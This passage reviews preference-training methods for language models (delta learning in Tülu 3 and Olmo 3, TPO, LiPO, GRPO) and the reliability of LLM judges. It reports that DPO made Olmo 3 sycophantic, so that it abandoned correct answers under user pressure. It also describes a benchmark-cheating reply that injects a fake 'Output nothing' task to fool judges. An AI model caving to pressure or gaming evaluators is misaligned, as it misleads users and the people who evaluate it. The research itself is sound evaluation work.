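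The main test was based on a realistic recipe, the one the Allen Institute for AI used to build the preference data for Tülu 3. Strong models generated a pool of answers to each of 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scored them, and the developers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. The labelling cost about $10,000. The researchers kept the prompts and the starting model but generated only two responses per prompt, one from a small model and one from a smaller model of the same family. They always labelled the larger model's response as preferred, without using a judge.

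| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched Tülu 3's and took about 6% as much computation to generate, although GPT-4o rated its preferred responses at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's. The labels based on model size agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o lowered the average slightly, to 62.9.

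They then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the average gap in GPT-4o's scores until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred response mattered mainly when it was well below that of the model under training, and raising it beyond that model's level added little. DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model improved the starting model more than fine-tuning on the 72B model's responses did.

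So the gap matters more than the quality of the better response, within limits. Preferring the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model lowered the average below that of the starting model. In those runs the log-probabilities of both responses fell, and the researchers suspect that DPO was pushing down rejected responses that were much better than the model's own. All 21 pairings also came from one model family and were used to train one starting model.

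The researchers prove that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student when the models are simple linear classifiers. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Suppose the cosine of this angle is 0.6 for the student, 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the worse one. Their accuracies are then 70%, 60% and 53%. Training moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse one's. This difference has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 along the true direction, so it can improve the student even though both teachers are less accurate.

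The rest of the difference is error, which does the most harm when it points in the same direction as errors the student already makes. This rarely happens with unrelated errors in a space with many dimensions, because they are almost at right angles. The student therefore improves if training stops before it absorbs too much of the teachers' errors. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, so the proof gives less assurance about them.

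### What developers chose

Major developers have collected more than two responses per prompt for years. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, but OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model. Meta's preference data for Llama 3 included triples in which an edited response ranked above the chosen response, which ranked above the rejected one. The edited response would be a natural gold response for TPO.

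*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the most detailed recent account of pair construction. The developers trained each model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the "Think" models, which write long chains of reasoning before answering, they used 200,000 delta-learning pairs. Qwen3-32B generated every preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's responses had made the Olmo model worse, but the same responses became useful once the developers paired them with poor ones.

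According to *Olmo 3*, a pool was impractical for the reasoning models because the earlier method needed many different models to produce useful contrasts, and few models with open reasoning traces existed. For the "Instruct" models, which answer directly, *Olmo 3* used both delta learning and a pool. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe the mixture as 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. *Olmo 3* reports that the two main kinds of pair gave complementary gains.

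The Instruct models' scores after each stage show which stages produced the developers' gains. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected, and AIME is a mathematics competition for school students.

| Benchmark | 7B: fine-tuning | 7B: DPO | 7B: reinforcement learning | 32B: fine-tuning | 32B: DPO | 32B: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
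| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO on pairs accounts for all of the net gain on AlpacaEval 2 and much of the gain in mathematics. It also lowered the 32B model's safety score by 3.2 points. The developers found that stopping early was important, so they tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate. Their finding fits the theory of delta learning, in which a model that trains for longer eventually learns the teachers' errors.

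A recipe like this is evidence that its developers found DPO worth an extra training stage, and that pairs were good enough for a competitive open model. It is weak evidence about triples or ranking losses, because a developer may leave out a method for lack of time, software or interest. The table also doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the stages, because reinforcement learning started from the DPO-trained model.

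Preference pairs do not always add much after fine-tuning. In Sencar and colleagues' project, experts compared answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the model fine-tuned on the curated responses in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs gave a much smaller advantage, 28.0% to 20.9%, which was not statistically significant.

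### Side effects of choosing pairs by their source

Delta learning saves the cost of a judge, but the label then records only which model wrote the response. Suppose that model C writes every preferred response and model R every rejected one. Given responses y₁ and y₂ in random order, the odds that y₁ is the preferred one are

[p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁)] ÷ [p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂)]

This is a Bradley–Terry model in which the score of a response is log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)], the point from which Blank and colleagues begin their analysis. Putting that score into the formula for DPO's ideal policy gives

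π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · [p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x)]^(1/β) / Z(x)

The formula depends only on the ratio between the two source models' probabilities, which helps explain why the preferred responses need not be excellent. The exponent greatly amplifies this ratio. At β = 0.1, a response that C is 1.5 times as likely to write as R gains a factor of 58 over one that both are equally likely to write. Real training stops long before this point, but it shifts the model in the same direction on every trait where C and R differ, whether or not the trait is desirable.

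Blank and colleagues found such a trait in Olmo 3. They asked models multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, then had the user object, for example by saying the answer was wrong and the model should admit it. The 7B Instruct model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

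Most of the increase came from the delta-learning pairs. Qwen3-32B gave in to such pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on different source pairs, the log ratio of the two sources' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

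Inspecting the pairs would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the dataset was multi-turn conversations. The user corrected a fact in 11 examples, and the model did not abandon a right answer in any of them. Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs had little effect. Six other preference losses, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, while fine-tuning on the preferred responses caused less than half of DPO's increase. A different loss on the same pairs is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

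This gives a varied pool an advantage that benchmark averages do not measure. Training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected from 23 models raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Blank and colleagues saw a similar contrast with Tülu 3. Its official DPO stage, which also used a pool, slightly reduced the rate, but the rate more than doubled when they regenerated the responses to the same prompts with the two Qwen3 models. Their explanation is that mixing many sources makes it less likely that one very compliant model writes all the preferred responses. The methods also label pairs differently, so variety may not be the only cause.

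### Groups of responses in reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses every response in the group that the policy generates for a prompt, so it doesn't need to select a pair. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, and correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The group average replaces PPO's separate value model, which is one reason Liu and colleagues regard such methods as easier to scale.

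GRPO is closely related to the ranking losses. With one right response and two wrong ones, the advantages are 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. Up to a factor of β, these are the weights that a Plackett–Luce loss for choosing the best of three gives the responses at the start of training. They then differ because GRPO keeps generating new groups and computes advantages from their rewards, while the weights in an offline ranking loss shrink as the policy learns to rank a fixed set of responses.

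Extra responses are useful here partly because a group provides no training signal when all its rewards are equal. The Olmo 3 developers discard such groups and generate more to keep the batch full. They also skip the original GRPO's step of dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. With that step, a single right answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.6, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right. Without it, the figures are 0.875 and 0.5, so very hard prompts have less influence. Generation is the bottleneck in this stage, and a full-scale run typically uses at least eight times as many machines for generation as for training.

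The Olmo family switched from PPO to GRPO but kept DPO. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the generation before Olmo 3, describes the switch to GRPO for the 32B model's reinforcement learning, which removed the need for a reward model in that stage. According to *Olmo 3*, most other recent projects to build reasoning models had left out preference training, with SmolLM3 as an exception.

To test whether they could do the same, the Olmo 3 developers started reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model from either the fine-tuned checkpoint or the DPO checkpoint. The better starting point depended on the benchmark, but DPO was preferable overall. DPO also raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem was right, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reward.

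## Whether higher scores mean better alignment

Most reported gains from extra responses are higher win rates with LLM judges or more correct answers on school-type tests. Alignment in the usual sense also covers honesty, refusal of harmful requests and behaviour under pressure. A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. Olmo 3's DPO stage, for example, greatly improved the 32B model's AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered its safety score.

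### What LLM judges reward

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked the Arena-Hard judge to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. They repeated this with four judge models. The average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

These correlations don't prove that style caused the verdicts, because a good overall impression could raise every rating. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers altered their highest-scoring model's answers in one respect at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. A false statement in a technical answer is harder to notice than sarcasm, and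 people might also miss it, but a benchmark with these penalties is a poor test of honesty.

Feuer and colleagues also assembled SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing tests with known answers, and used it to measure what DPO changes. They started from versions of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on three different datasets and ran DPO on UltraFeedback. The table shows the change in points:

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
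|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mixture | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

World knowledge fell every time. The changes in instruction-following are all within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model became clearly safer. Points of win rate and points of accuracy aren't comparable, so the larger numbers in the last column don't by themselves show that the judge's scores overstate the improvement. But the UltraChat model improved on Arena-Hard without clearly improving on anything else.

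The paper's claim that judge preferences do not correlate with concrete measures is too strong. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Human votes on Chatbot Arena had somewhat higher correlations, at 0.65 and 0.68. Because human preferences also differ from the test results, a judge that imitated human voters perfectly would still leave part of the gap.

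A model can even score well without answering. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted "null models" that gave the same reply to every prompt. Replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. A reply that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions did far better. It contained a fake task, "Output nothing", and two empty answers, which the judge compared instead of the real ones. Because the empty answers were identical, the judge tended to pick the first, which carried the null model's label. Another part of the reply had the same effect when the benchmark swapped the order of the models' replies.

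| Benchmark | Handwritten reply | With an optimised opening | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 76.8 | 86.5 | 57.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 67.2 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues optimised the opening on UltraFeedback prompts, without access to the benchmarks' questions. The cheating reply was short, so the length correction raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was only 76.9% before correction. None of this suggests that DPO or TPO models cheat. Offline training never queries the benchmark's judge, so a model is very unlikely to produce such a reply by chance. Longer answers and a more pleasing style are much more likely to inflate a model's score.

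### Newer judges

These findings describe judges from 2023 and 2024. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including models released up to April 2026, in about 541,000 judgements, and measured a bias towards long answers of less than 0.011 for every judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) still found such a bias when it padded answers with harmless filler. The bias was 0.547 for a small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. The two studies tested length differently, so their numbers aren't comparable, but length now seems a smaller problem with good judges than it was in the 2024 studies.

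The order of the answers still affects judges' verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. In the larger study, two judges in commercial use had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but also a strong position bias, so repeating the same question would not expose this bias. Judges also moved by up to 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a judge that does well on one kind of task needs checking again on the next.

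Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three independent judges would be right 90% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives only 82%.

### The judge in the TPO experiments

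Arena-Hard's default judge was GPT-4-turbo, but Saeidi and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o, which was cheaper and, in their view, more reliable. To check this choice, they had both models judge the same answers from a TPO model, then asked three volunteer researchers to assess the judgements on 100 samples. GPT-4o's judgements were closer to the volunteers'.

This check is reasonable but small. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time, an estimate of its error rate from 100 samples has a standard error of 4 percentage points. All the answers came from TPO, so the check can't show whether GPT-4o is equally accurate on answers from DPO or SimPO, as a comparison between methods requires.

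Saeidi and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge every method, so the change of judge doesn't automatically favour TPO. But their scores can't be compared with those in *SimPO*, and Saeidi and colleagues attribute the large differences between the two papers to the judge. A new judge can also change which method scores higher, as it did for DPO and a ranking loss in Tang and Feng's experiments. TPO's small Arena-Hard lead on instruction-tuned Llama 3 could disappear under another judge, while its larger lead on Mistral is less likely to.

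### LiPO's reward model, independent judge and human raters

The LiPO experiments carried a more direct risk of circular evaluation. Liu, Qin and colleagues used a reward model to label their lists of eight responses, then used the same model to choose which checkpoint of each run to keep. On held-out pairs, its preferences matched human ones 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue. A policy trained on the reward model's labels can learn its mistakes, and choosing checkpoints by the same model's scores would then favour those that reproduce the mistakes most closely.

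The dialogue results show the inflation. The reward model scored the DPO model's answer above the dataset's target 91% of the time, while PaLM 2, which was not used in training, rated it better 45% of the time. PaLM 2 could also declare a tie, which may explain some of the gap.

The researchers therefore reported PaLM 2's verdicts and ran human evaluations on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three raters judged each set of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They rated every answer from 1 to 5 and picked the best of three. The table shows LiPO-λ's lead over DPO by each measure:

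| Task and policy size | Reward model, points | PaLM 2, points | Human choice of best, points | Human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770 million parameters | 2.1 | 1.2 | 21 | 0.17 |
| Summaries, 11 billion | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 1.5 | 3.1 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Dialogue, 11 billion | 0.8 | 1.0 | – | – |

LiPO-λ came out ahead on every measure, so its advantage isn't just a product of the reward model, but the size of that advantage varied. Human raters saw the largest difference on summaries from the small model, where PaLM 2's ratings showed almost none. With the larger model, the human raters' preference nearly vanished. The 21-point lead comes from choices among three answers, so it isn't on the same scale as a win rate against a fixed target.

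The instructions given to PaLM 2 may also have favoured length on the dialogue task. They contained three worked examples, and the longer answer won in each. One winning answer, about sweet garam masala, described risotto as a sweet curry, yet the explanation cited its "specific and diverse uses" as a strength. If LiPO-λ wrote longer answers than DPO, a preference for length would have helped it.

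Every loss in the human evaluation used eight responses, so the evaluation doesn't show that people prefer a model trained on three responses to one trained on two.

### Safety and honesty

The training data in these studies mostly leave out safety. UltraFeedback is not meant to cover it. LiPO's reward model for dialogue was trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, so neither the reward model's labels nor LiPO's evaluation covered harmful requests.

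Saeidi and colleagues leave safety and honesty to future work. They suggest that TPO could suit tasks with several goals, such as being both safe and helpful, and that its data would be easier to collect than the separate sets of pairs some other methods need. They tested neither suggestion.

The nearest they come to testing honesty is TruthfulQA, the test on common misconceptions. In the Base setting, TPO led DPO by between 4 and 11 points on Llama 3 and by 1 to 4 on Mistral. As with GSM8K, DPO's fine-tuned checkpoint may explain much of that lead. When both methods started from instruction-tuned models, the scores were much closer:

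| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.7 | 66.8 |
| DPO | 59.0 | 66.7 |
| SimPO | 60.7 | 68.4 |
| TPO, second-ranked response as preferred | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| TPO, third | 58.8 | 68.7 |
| TPO, fourth | 55.2 | 68.0 |

SimPO, which trains on pairs of responses, had the highest TruthfulQA score on Llama 3 and came within a point of the best TPO model on Mistral, so a third response brought no consistent gain in truthfulness. TruthfulQA also measures only part of honesty. A model can correctly identify a misconception as false and still agree with a user who insists on it, as Olmo 3 often did after DPO.

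No published study seems to have tested TPO or LiPO-λ on refusals or on behaviour under pressure. Such a test would be useful because DPO made models refuse less often when Razin and colleagues trained them mostly on pairs of refusals. A third response sampled from the same model would often be another refusal, and a ranking loss could still push probability towards unsafe answers.

TPO might avoid this if its gold response is a refusal, because it trains the model to imitate that response directly. But DPO with a fine-tuning term also avoided it, using only two responses. A useful test would compare TPO with that version of DPO on both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test of harmful requests alone.

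### One judge's ranking and many people's preferences

In most of these studies, a single model, either GPT-4 or a reward model, ranked the responses. A longer ranking gives more detail about that model's preferences, but it doesn't show whether people disagree with them.

Full rankings from many people can reveal more than pairwise comparisons can. Suppose half of all users rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if all users were indifferent and chose at random. Full rankings would differ between the two cases, because the divided users produce only two of the six possible orders, while indifferent users produce all six equally often.

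According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) make a general argument of this kind, that pairwise labels can mix up the preferences of different groups in ways that no analysis can undo without further structure. This is a reason to collect comparisons of three responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the prior question of whether an observed split reflects lasting differences between people or ties that a forced choice has hidden. Disagreement can also come from a vague prompt (*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026), and then a clearer prompt would be the better remedy.

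The ordinary ranking loss makes poor use of this information because it fits one set of scores to everybody. For the two opposed groups, a short calculation shows that the best-fitting Plackett–Luce model gives B a score 0.35 higher than A and C. That model predicts that people will put B first 41% of the time, although nobody does. With β = 0.1, DPO's ideal policy would multiply the odds of B over either alternative by 32. This favours the compromise answer, which may or may not be what a developer wants.

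Wills and colleagues' check on the Bradley–Terry model would not detect the division either. It adds the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A, and the sum must be zero if the model holds. Here all three are zero, so the pairs fit the model perfectly.

Adding responses can also change which answer DPO favours. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that when people differ, DPO's policy follows the Borda count, which ranks each response by how often it beats the alternatives. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If the data compare only A with B, A wins 60% of the time and DPO favours it. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A still wins 60%, so DPO favours B even though people's preferences are the same.

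A method has to separate groups with different preferences in order to serve them. Some extensions of DPO estimate which hidden group each person belongs to and train a policy for each group. Another approach is to record where the preferences come from. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned answers from a long-running international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons representing people in 20 countries. Each of its "triplets" is a prompt with one preferred and one rejected response, so the method is ordinary DPO on pairs, with a separate model for each country tested.

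Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan (176 in total) judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country's values than the baselines' answers. The evaluation used the 36 prompts with the largest differences according to an automated judge, so the effect on everyday questions is probably smaller. Two responses per prompt were enough to move a model towards a country's values because the data recorded whose preferences they represented. The dataset also retains disagreement within a country, but training one model on everyone from that country merges their preferences.
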